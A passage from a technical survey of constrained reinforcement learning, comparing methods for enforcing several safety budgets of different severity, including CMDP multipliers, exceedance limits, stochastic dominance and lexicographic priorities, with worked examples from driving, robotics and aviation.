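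Four years later, researchers at the University of Toronto, the self-driving company Nuro and elsewhere objected that a limit on the average over whole episodes can permit dangerous behaviour in rare situations. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher et al., 2024) therefore limits the expected future violations after every action the policy might take in any state it can reach. If a car enters an icy junction once in a thousand drives, violations there barely affect the average, but the limit still applies in full.

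This requirement needs a multiplier for every state and action, which is far too many to adjust one by one. Zhou and colleagues replaced them with a formula. Write Q_i for the predicted future violations of constraint i after a given action. The weight on reward is

exp(−κ (Q_1 + … + Q_k)),

and the weight on avoiding violations of constraint i is w_i Q_i. The designer chooses κ and the w_i. With one constraint and both settings at 1, a prediction of 0.1 violations gives a weight of 0.90 on reward and 0.1 on safety. A prediction of 2 violations gives 0.14 on reward and 2 on safety. The policy thus learns mostly from reward where the road is clear and almost entirely from safety when trouble is near.

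The method has a serious shortcoming as a way to enforce a severity table. Its formal definition gives all constraints the same limit, ε, so a collision and a drift out of lane would have the same ceiling. The formula above omits the limit entirely, because Zhou and colleagues assume ε is small and drop it. That leaves the weights w_i, which somebody has to choose.

They combined the formula with Recovery RL, an existing method that switches to a second policy when predicted violations are too high. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. The figures are averages over five training runs.

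| Method | Reward | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 1,134 | 69.70 | 0.39 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 | 0.42 |
| Objective Suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
| Objective Suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.93 | 0.54 |

The version in the last row had 3.54 fewer collisions than Recovery RL and 0.12 more collapses, or about 30 fewer collisions for each extra collapse. The difference in collapses is small relative to the variation between runs, so it may be chance. If it is real, whether the robot became safer depends on how bad a collapse is compared with a collision, and nobody set a limit that would settle this.

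Recovery RL alone was very sensitive to the weight on collapsing. Its recovery policy ignored obstacles when the weight was high and tended to collapse in front of them when it was low. Zhou and colleagues believe their formula eased this conflict.

In simulated driving, Objective Suppression reduced average collisions from 0.24 to 0.078 compared with Recovery RL, and the lane-departure measure from 33 to 13. Average reward fell by a third, from 125 to 83, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a small loss. On Nuro's own driving data, a variant of the method improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38%. Because hard braking is much more common than crashing, a combined count of both would probably have shown a large gain in safety even though the collision rate had hardly changed.

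### Three budgets on ten tasks

In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) gave each constraint its own budget when training simulated robots to circle, reach goals, push objects and press buttons. One budget covered collisions or crossing a boundary, another covered moving too fast, and in the harder version of each task a third covered moving too slowly. Training was offline, meaning that the program learned only from recorded runs.

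Ni and colleagues score a policy by its largest ratio of cost to budget, so a score of at most 1 means the policy met every budget.

CORMA is a sequence model, which predicts the next action from recent events much as a language model predicts the next word. Its input includes what is left of each budget and a target for the reward still to be earned. If the target is unrealistically high, the model will exceed its budgets. CORMA therefore has a separate small network for each budget, trained on recorded runs that had a low cost of that kind and a high reward. Each network predicts how much reward is achievable and how uncertain that prediction is. Another network, the router, weights the predictions according to the current state and the remaining budgets.

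The combined target is an average in which more certain predictions count for more. Suppose the collision network predicts 60 with a standard deviation of 5, the speed network predicts 90 with a standard deviation of 20, and the router weights them equally. The target is then

(60/25 + 90/400) ÷ (1/25 + 1/400) ≈ 62.

This is slightly above the lower figure. The average doesn't guarantee that the target stays within the tightest budget, so the evidence for CORMA is experimental.

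Ni and colleagues compared it with many other methods, including PDCA, which they adapted to handle several constraints by giving each constraint its own multiplier. Rewards in the next table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Budgets | PDCA reward | PDCA largest ratio | CORMA reward | CORMA largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 2 | 87.7 | 0.98 | 84.8 | 0.89 |
| Ball, circle | 3 | 78.7 | 1.76 | 80.9 | 0.89 |
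| Car, circle | 2 | 81.3 | 0.97 | 78.4 | 0.98 |
| Car, circle | 3 | 71.6 | 1.79 | 70.8 | 0.97 |

PDCA met both budgets when there were two, but with three it exceeded at least one by more than 75%. In the main comparison of ten tasks, it exceeded at least one budget in all eight that had three constraints. CORMA's ratio stayed between 0.89 and 0.98 in all ten.

Further tests in the appendix are less tidy. They use five combinations of budgets for each of six tasks.

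| Method | Two budgets met | Three budgets met |
|---|---|---|
| PDCA | 9 of 15 combinations | 0 of 15 |
| CORMA | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

CORMA's worst ratio was 1.09. PDCA's failures show that a method can look reliable with two budgets and fail consistently with three. But PDCA is only one method, adapted by researchers proposing a rival method, and it had to learn from fixed recordings, so its failures don't rule out handling three budgets with separate multipliers.

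The best evidence for keeping the hazards separate comes from a version of CORMA with a single network in place of the separate ones. This network predicted achievable reward from all the budgets together. That version exceeded a budget in all ten tasks, with ratios from 1.19 to 1.87. Ni and colleagues also found that the parts had to be trained in sequence. Training them together gave slightly more reward on four tasks, but the average ratio rose from 0.94 to 2.48.

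The paper reports costs as fractions of their budgets but does not state the budgets. To test CORMA on unfamiliar combinations of budgets, Ni and colleagues changed them by up to about 15% (root mean square across the constraints). CORMA still met every budget on nine tasks when the changes were under 5%. This is useful for a robot whose limits need occasional adjustment, but it does not show how the method would perform if one budget were a million times smaller than another.

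### When the budgets conflict

Two constraints can push a policy in opposite directions. A robot that is hitting obstacles should usually slow down, and one that is moving too slowly should speed up. If both budgets are exceeded and the two corrections are about equally strong, they cancel and the policy barely changes. Steering earlier might meet both budgets, but adjusting the robot's speed does not teach it to do that.

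Ni and colleagues describe two earlier remedies. GradS removes redundant and conflicting corrections before the policy changes. SDAC looks for a change that moves an unsafe policy back within the limits by solving a single optimisation problem with one condition per constraint. Both methods require more than adding a term to L for each budget.

Sometimes no policy meets every budget. Suppose a robot needs at least 300 slow steps per episode to stay within its collision budget, but its budget for slow steps is only 200. Whatever the policy does, it exceeds at least one budget, and that budget's multiplier rises. Over many updates both multipliers can grow without limit, until the reward has almost no influence on the policy.

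An aggregate cost would avoid this deadlock by letting the robot exceed one limit if it stayed far enough below the other. Training would go more smoothly, but the designer might never learn that the requirements were incompatible. With separate budgets, multipliers that never stop rising are at least a warning that somebody may have to relax a limit or redesign the robot.

Theorists usually exclude such cases by assumption. Li and colleagues assume the Slater condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly inside every limit. For part of their work, they also assume that the designer already has such a policy and knows its costs. For this policy, they suggest a cautious rule-based driving program that prioritizes avoiding collisions and keeps to speed limits.

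The method starts from a known safe policy and overestimates costs as it learns. With high probability, it never runs a policy that breaks a constraint. If the designer has no known safe policy, the method has to find one, and the total violation during learning stays below a constant. These guarantees cover problems with finitely many states and actions, so they don't extend directly to a neural network that flies an aircraft.

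### Very small budgets

The budgets in a severity table differ enormously in size, which upsets the multiplier updates. Suppose the flight controller's rate of minor failures is 10% above its ceiling and its crash rate is 100 times its ceiling. The excesses are

minor: 1.1 × 10^-3 − 10^-3 = 10^-4
catastrophic: 10^-7 − 10^-9 ≈ 10^-7.

With the same step size, the multiplier for minor failures rises about a thousand times as fast as the one for crashes, even though the crash rate breaches its ceiling far more severely. The crash multiplier must also reach a much higher value. In the example with three policies, a multiplier of 2.5 per ceiling equals a weight of 2.5 billion per crash.

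The designer can correct the scale by dividing each cost by its ceiling, as Ni and colleagues do in their scores. The excesses become 0.1 for minor failures and 99 for crashes, so the crash multiplier now rises faster. The division changes only the units, so the budgets remain separate.

A separate budget doesn't help with crashes that never happen in training. Suppose the program runs 1,000 one-hour episodes before each update. At a crash rate of 10^-7 per hour, only about one update in 10,000 will include a crash. In all the others, the measured crash rate is zero and the crash multiplier falls by η, or stays at zero if already there. When a crash does occur, the measured rate is 10^-3 per hour, a million times the ceiling, and the multiplier jumps by about a million times η. If no further crash occurred, the multiplier would take about a million updates to come back down.

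Ignoring the floor at zero, these changes average to the correct value of 99η per update. But a training run of 5,000 updates would have a 61% chance of containing no crashes. The multiplier would then never rise, and the cost estimator would have no examples to learn from about which actions lead to crashes. Separate budgets make this failure easier to notice, but they don't add crashes to the training data.

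One way around this is to simulate the dangerous situation on purpose, as the designers of ACAS X did by starting with two aircraft already approaching each other. Suppose that such encounters occur once in 100,000 flight hours. The crash ceiling then allows one crash in 10,000 encounters:

10^-5 × 10^-4 = 10^-9 per hour.

The program can now train on encounters with a budget of 10^-4 per encounter. A controller that exceeds this by a factor of 100 will crash about ten times in every thousand encounters, which provides ample data for both the multiplier and the estimator. The calculation relies on the designer knowing how often each dangerous situation arises and simulating it realistically, so it can't cover situations that nobody thought of.

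### Tracking what is left of each budget

Another approach checks each action against the remaining budget instead of using multipliers. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, first ignore reward and learn the lowest expected future cost achievable after each action. The policy then learns to maximise reward using only actions for which that cost does not exceed the remaining budget.

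If nothing is random, the remaining budget is the original budget minus the cost incurred so far, adjusted for discounting. This rule fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the remaining budget is 3, and an action costs 0.2 immediately and leads with equal probability to a state where the minimum further cost is 0.5 or to one where it is 3.5. The lowest expected cost is 0.2 + 2 = 2.2, so the action is permitted. The rule leaves the policy a budget of 2.8 in either state, which is less than the 3.5 required in the second, so no action is allowed there.

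Brahmanage and Kumar therefore set the new budget to the lowest expected cost from the state actually reached, plus whatever could be spared before. In the example, 3 − 2.2 = 0.8 could be spared, so the budget becomes 1.3 after good luck and 4.3 after bad luck. The average is still 2.8. They prove that this rule always permits some action and keeps the expected total within the original budget. In experiments with one cost at a time, the method met its limit in all 38 benchmark tasks.

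The rule still limits an average, because it allows larger budgets for unlucky episodes and smaller ones for lucky episodes. But a designer can use the method to enforce a probability ceiling by setting the cost of a crash to 1.

To handle several hazards, Brahmanage and Kumar propose tracking each remaining budget separately and permitting only actions that pass every check. They describe this version in an appendix but do not test it. Its advantage is that the program can learn the lowest cost for each hazard separately, before there is any policy on which the constraints could have conflicting effects.

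However, the proof that some action is always permitted covers only one cost. Suppose the remaining budgets allow one collision and one slow step. Braking would lead to two slow steps and no collisions, while accelerating would lead to two collisions and no slow steps. Each budget could be met alone, but neither action meets both. Conflicting budgets are therefore a problem for this method too, although here they result in a state with no permitted action.

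### Kinds of harm and degrees of harm

A separate budget for each kind of hazard can still combine harms of different severity. The simulated driving test by Zhou and colleagues counts collisions with kerbs and pedestrians in the same signal. Limiting collisions and lane departures separately stops the policy from offsetting one with the other, but within the collision budget it can still hit more pedestrians if it hits fewer kerbs.

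| Work | Separate signals in the experiments | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kalweit and colleagues, 2020 | Safety, keeping right, comfort | One for each |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | Collisions and collapses, or collisions and lane departures | One shared limit in the definition |
| Ni and colleagues, 2026 | Collisions or boundaries, high speed, low speed | One for each |
| Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026 | A single cost | One |

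The aviation table classifies failures by both kind and severity. A designer could do the same by splitting any signal that mixes severities. For a car, collisions could have one signal for contact that only scratches paint, another for probable injury and a third for probable death, each with its own budget. The training methods would need no new mathematics, since a constraint can apply to any event that the simulator can detect.

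None of the four works in the table sets budgets by severity class or reports budgets spanning several orders of magnitude. Their tests are also too short to check a strict ceiling. Ni and colleagues ran 20 episodes for each of five training runs. Even without a crash, those 100 episodes would support only a claim that the crash rate is below about 3%.

A smaller experiment would be feasible. A researcher could define four severities of collision in a simulator and limit them, from least to most severe, to one in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 episodes. Confirming the strictest limit with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 episodes without a collision of the most severe kind. At Safety Gym's 1,000 steps per episode, that is 30 million steps, less than a third of what Ray and colleagues used to train each four-legged robot.

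## Limiting the whole severity distribution, or ranking harms by priority

Separate budgets for each severity class don't encode which class is worse. Nuclear engineers have long used limits that depend on the order of severity, and a designer can copy those limits into a CMDP. Some researchers go further and rank harms so that no gain in reward can justify any increase in the worst one.

### From single accidents to exceedance rates

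In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed that the permitted frequency of a reactor accident should fall as its consequences grow. Regulators then judged reactors by whether they could withstand a few chosen accidents, an approach Farmer thought arbitrary (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). His limit covered accidents of every size, measured in curies of radioactive iodine-131.

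Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, describe the limit as a line with a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic axes, so an accident that releases ten times as much iodine must be about 32 times rarer. Farmer made the line this steep because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Later British papers used a slope of −1, which keeps frequency times release constant along the line.

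Like an aviation ceiling, Farmer's limit applied to one accident at a time. Suppose it permits a release of 1,000 curies once in 10,000 years. If a reactor could release that amount in 50 different ways, each occurring once in 11,000 years, each would meet the limit, yet such a release would happen about once every 220 years. Farmer assumed that only a few accidents would lie near the limit. Okrent (1975), in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, pointed out that the limit does not guarantee this.

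Staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission dealt with the problem much as British aviation regulators had, by setting informal goals of 10^-6 for a major accident of any kind and 10^-7 for any single scenario. A Canadian proposal of 1978 would instead have had applicants predict the rate and radiation dose of every accident, sum the rates within each range of doses, and compare each sum with a limit.

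Cox and Baybutt (1982) favoured a limit on the exceedance rate G(x), the rate of all events of severity x or greater, at every x, much like the limit that FN-criterion lines set for deaths. They argued that Farmer's line could not adequately account for overall risk. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) replied that the line is a probability density, so the overall risk is easy to calculate from it. That answers Okrent only if the line limits all accidents of similar size together, but Griesmeyer and Okrent describe it as a test for each individual accident.

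An exceedance curve also determines the average harm:

expected harm per hour = ∫ G(x) dx, from x = 0 upwards.

If a policy's exceedance curve stays below a limit L(x) at every severity x, its expected harm can't exceed the area under L. Limiting exceedance rates therefore also limits average harm, but a limit on average harm alone constrains the curve's shape only loosely.

### Counting an event at every level it reaches

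To put exceedance rates into a CMDP, the designer chooses severity thresholds x_1 to x_m. The j-th cost signal is 1 for each event with a severity of at least x_j and 0 otherwise, and each signal has its own budget. The flight controller would have these four signals:

| Event | Minor or worse | Major or worse | Hazardous or worse | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
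| Major failure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazardous failure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Budget per hour | 10^-3 | 10^-5 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 |

The counts are nested, so every crash also counts as "major or worse". Exclusive classes, where a crash would add 1 only to the last column, would create a loophole. Suppose a controller causes major failures at exactly their ceiling and no hazardous ones. If it makes some of those failures worse, so that a passenger dies instead of breaking an arm, they leave the major count, and the controller can cause more injuries without exceeding the major ceiling.

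The loophole is small under aviation's ratios. The hazardous ceiling of 10^-7 is 1% of the major ceiling, so the controller can gain at most about 1% of its major budget. The gain could reach about 10% if each class's ceiling were one-tenth of the previous one, and 100% if all classes had the same budget, as kinds of harm do in Safety Gym.

The loophole can have a larger effect during training. While hazardous failures are within their budget, their multiplier may be zero. If the multiplier for major failures is 0.2, exclusive counting penalizes an injury by 0.2 and a death by zero, so training favors the death over the injury until the hazardous multiplier rises. With nested counting, an event's penalty is the sum of the multipliers for every severity level it reaches. The death then has a penalty of at least 0.2, and making an event worse can never reduce its penalty.

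Nested budgets are slightly stricter than the table. A controller with all four rates exactly at their ceilings would cause major or worse events at a rate of 1.0101 × 10^-5, about 1% over the budget but well within the FAA's leeway for estimates.

Severity thresholds don't distinguish between harms that fall between the same two thresholds. If a car's collision thresholds are 10 and 30 kilometres per hour, an impact at 29 counts the same as one at 11. Adding thresholds narrows the ranges, but each new threshold adds another budget.

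### A benchmark for the whole distribution

*Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2012) limits a distribution at every level at once. The designer supplies a benchmark Y, an acceptable distribution of outcomes. Haskell and Jain mainly discuss rewards, and require that at every level η the policy's expected shortfall (the average amount by which the reward falls below η) be no larger than the benchmark's.

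For costs, the corresponding quantity is the expected excess. Write z for the harm in one step and (z − η)+ for the amount by which it exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. The policy must satisfy

E[(z − η)+] ≤ E[(Y − η)+] for every η in the benchmark's range.

This condition suits a designer who thinks that large harms deserve extra weight but can't say how much. It holds exactly when the policy does at least as well as the benchmark under every weighting that rises with severity at a constant or increasing rate, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

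Haskell and Jain prove that the problem is still a linear programme, like an ordinary CMDP. If μ(s, a) is the long-run share of steps in which the policy is in state s and takes action a, the average excess at level η is

Σ μ(s, a) (z(s, a) − η)+.

For a given η, the excess in each state and action is a known number, so the constraint is linear in μ. There is one such inequality for every η, possibly infinitely many, but if the benchmark has only finitely many possible values, it is enough to check the inequality at those values. The solution also gives a weight for each outcome, so a function replaces the single multiplier.

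This requirement is weaker than a limit on every exceedance rate. The next table shows how far a policy could exceed each ceiling if it caused only that class of harm. It uses the earlier scale, on which minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failures do 1, 100, 10^4 and 10^6 units of harm. The benchmark has every class at its ceiling, and each step is one hour.

| Only harm caused | Exceedance budgets | Stochastic dominance | Best weighted sum |
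|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 × ceiling | 4 × ceiling | 4 × ceiling |
| Major | 1 × ceiling | About 3 × ceiling | 4 × ceiling |
| Hazardous | 1 × ceiling | About 2 × ceiling | 4 × ceiling |
| Catastrophic | 1 × ceiling | 1 × ceiling | 4 × ceiling |

The figure for hazardous failures comes from the level η = 100. The benchmark's expected excess there is

9,900 × 10^-7 + 999,900 × 10^-9 ≈ 0.00199.

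A policy that causes only hazardous failures at rate p has an expected excess of 9,900p, so p can reach about 2.01 × 10^-7. The benchmark allows for some crashes, and this policy has none, so it can use that allowance for hazardous failures. A policy can't use the allowance for hazardous failures to cause more crashes, because at η = 10^4 only crashes count, and the limit on their rate is exactly 10^-9.

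Stochastic dominance therefore lets a controller cause more mild harm in exchange for less severe harm, but not the reverse. Someone who wants to limit total harm but fears disasters might prefer it to the aviation table, under which a controller would fail for causing too many injuries even if it never crashed. Stochastic dominance would not satisfy a regulator who requires every ceiling to hold. How much extra mild harm it permits depends on the severity scale of 1 to 10^6, whereas exceedance budgets need only the order of the classes.

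### How many events, or whether any happen

Exceedance budgets limit the average number of severe events, and Haskell and Jain's constraint limits the distribution of harm across individual steps. Neither directly limits the probability that an episode contains any severe event. As in the shaking cabin example, an expected count can be far higher than that probability. Suppose a company has three policies for its delivery robots, and an episode is one shift.

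| Policy | Shifts with any injury | Injuries in each such shift | Expected injuries per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 |

A budget of 0.01 expected injuries allows A and B but rules out C. A 0.5% limit on the probability of any injury allows B and C but rules out A, although C injures five times as many people as A. If the robots keep working after an injury, a limit on probability alone does not count any victims after the first.

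Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) describe a way to train for such a limit in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*. They add the cost accumulated so far to the state, so the policy can tell how close the episode is to its limit. Every episode that passes the limit then loses the same total amount of reward, K, regardless of when it does so or by how much. The policy's objective becomes

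expected reward − K × P(the episode passes the limit).

They prove that a policy that maximises reward minus K times the probability of violation is also the best policy for some limit on that probability, and that this limit shrinks to zero as K grows. Suppose the highest possible reward is 100 if violations don't matter and 80 if none may happen. The best policy must score at least 80 after the penalty, and its reward is at most 100, so the penalty is at most 20 and the probability of violation is at most 20/K. With K = 2,000, that is 1%. To guarantee 10^-9, K would have to be 20 billion, and the policy would almost never experience the event that triggers the penalty.

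Because K is fixed, further harm in an episode that has already passed the limit adds no penalty. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a penalty proportional to the episode's total cost, which keeps discouraging further harm. A large enough penalty of this kind guarantees that the policy meets the probability limit, but the policy may be more cautious than necessary.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They train language models to finish tasks within limits on tokens, tool calls or steps, so their budgets limit resource use instead of harm. They warn that if training pools all the budgets into one constraint, a policy can exceed the tight budgets and make up for it by underspending on the generous ones. They therefore track the overspending rate separately for each budget.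 Of the objectives they compared, one that penalises both how often and how far the model overspends came closest on average to the best method at each budget.

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* adds a required level of confidence to the probability limit. The method treats each episode as a pass or a fail and updates a probability distribution for the true pass rate. During training it favours reward when confidence is high and safety when it is low. If every pass rate is equally plausible at the start, then after s safe episodes and no unsafe ones, the confidence that the true pass rate exceeds p is

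1 − p^(s+1).

Reaching 95% confidence in a pass rate above 99.9% takes 2,994 episodes without a failure.

### The worst harm first

A budget makes the policy reduce harm only to the limit, whereas lexicographic reinforcement learning has no such stopping point. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as optimal if it is best on the first objective, best on the second among the policies that tie for best on the first, and so on. A designer could make the crash rate the first objective, hazardous failures the second and reward the last.

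Suppose the manufacturer must choose between two policies for the flight controller that differ only in reward and crash rate.

| Policy | Reward | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 9 × 10^-10 |
| Timid | 1 | 8 × 10^-10 |

Both meet the ceiling of 10^-9, so under a CMDP the manufacturer selects Normal. Strict priority selects Timid and gives up 99% of the reward. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours, this reduces expected crashes from 0.045 to 0.04, so about 200 such fleets would have to give up 99% of their reward to prevent one crash.

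The manufacturer couldn't even be sure that Timid was safer, because telling the two rates apart by simple trial would take several hundred billion flight hours for each policy. With less data, the choice under strict priority would often depend on chance differences between the estimates. Two estimated rates are seldom exactly equal, so the lower-priority objectives would almost never affect the result.

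Skalse and colleagues handle this with a small tolerance, τ. In each state, one family of their algorithms keeps every action whose predicted value on the first objective is within τ of the best, then compares those actions on the second. To guarantee a strictly optimal policy, τ must be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, but the designer generally can't know that difference in advance. If τ is larger, small losses on the first objective can add up over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a τ of 0.001 lets the final policy fall short of the optimum on that objective by up to 0.1.

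Their other algorithms, which use multipliers, improve the policy on the first objective as far as possible, then treat the level reached as a constraint while improving the second. The constraint resembles a budget, but its value comes from training. Skalse and colleagues present this as an advantage when a designer wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know what level of safety is achievable.

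Skalse and colleagues tested lexicographic algorithms on a task where an agent had to cross a grid and avoid unsafe squares while random pushes sometimes moved it off course. One of the algorithms was the safest of all the methods but never earned any reward. Two others were about as safe as most of the rival methods and earned the most reward. In a simulated junction with dense traffic, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic ones still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. In a real car it would be dangerous, because the policy gets better at reaching its destination while its safety stays unacceptable. Checking the policy against a ceiling on collision probability would have shown that it was unfit to use.

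Strict priority is easier to defend when the first requirement is a yes-or-no rule. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) requires every forbidden action to score below the best permitted one, however much the agent would gain by taking it. An agent that follows such a rule doesn't give up reward to make a permitted action slightly safer. A crash rate has no natural cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable, so the designer has to choose one.

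### Priorities that stop at a threshold

A threshold draws that line. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea in reinforcement learning to a 1998 paper by Gábor and colleagues. Each objective except the last has a value beyond which further improvement doesn't count. If the aviation ceilings b_i are the thresholds, the comparison replaces each rate p_i with

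max(p_i, b_i).

Normal and Timid then both count as having a crash rate of 10^-9 in the comparison, so they tie, and the manufacturer selects Normal for its higher reward.

Tercan and Prabhu observe that the order of priority matters only when no policy can meet every threshold. Otherwise, the problem is an ordinary CMDP. They suggest solving a series of CMDPs, starting with only the most important constraint and adding the others in order of priority until no policy can meet them all.

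Ranking the harms resolves the earlier conflict, where a robot needed at least 300 slow steps per episode to stay within its collision budget but was allowed only 200. If collisions have priority, the robot stays within its collision budget and takes 300 slow steps. But ranking can hide a failure. If the lowest achievable crash rate were 5 × 10^-9, the method would still return a policy, and someone would have to notice that its crash rate was five times the ceiling.

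Some researchers set the threshold relative to the best achievable result. Tercan and Prabhu compare "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" with "in 30 minutes". The relative version is called slack. A slack of 20% would also select Normal here, because Normal's crash rate is 12.5% above Timid's. But if the best achievable crash rate were 5 × 10^-9, the same slack would permit 6 × 10^-9, because slack limits how much safety the designer gives up and sets no maximum for the harm itself.

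Thresholds also make learning harder. A common method, thresholded Q-learning, keeps the actions whose predicted future total meets the first threshold, then compares them on the next objective. Because this check ignores cost already incurred, it can accept actions that break the limit. If the limit is 3 and the episode has already incurred a cost of 2, an action with a predicted future cost of 2 passes but brings the total to 4. Tercan and Prabhu found that the method also fails on a common type of task, where reaching a goal is the top priority and the other objectives concern the route. They propose changing the policy directly, in a direction that improves the most important unmet objective without making higher-ranked ones worse. This worked in the cases where thresholded Q-learning had failed.

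In *LexiSafe* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues apply priorities to learning from recorded data. In their driving example, avoiding collisions comes first, obeying traffic rules second, and fuel efficiency or comfort last. Training reduces the costs in that order, then raises the reward. To keep this last phase from undoing the earlier safety training, the single-cost version adds a multiplier and a fixed cost limit, which make the phase very close to training with an ordinary budget. Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and better performance than constrained methods on a standard set of robot and driving tasks.

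*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) objects that the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary, and considers strict priority less controversial. The 10^-9 ceiling supports the objection, since it rests partly on a guess. But strict priority treats any reduction in the crash rate, however small, as worth any loss of reward, so a manufacturer that chose Timid over Normal would also have to justify its choice.
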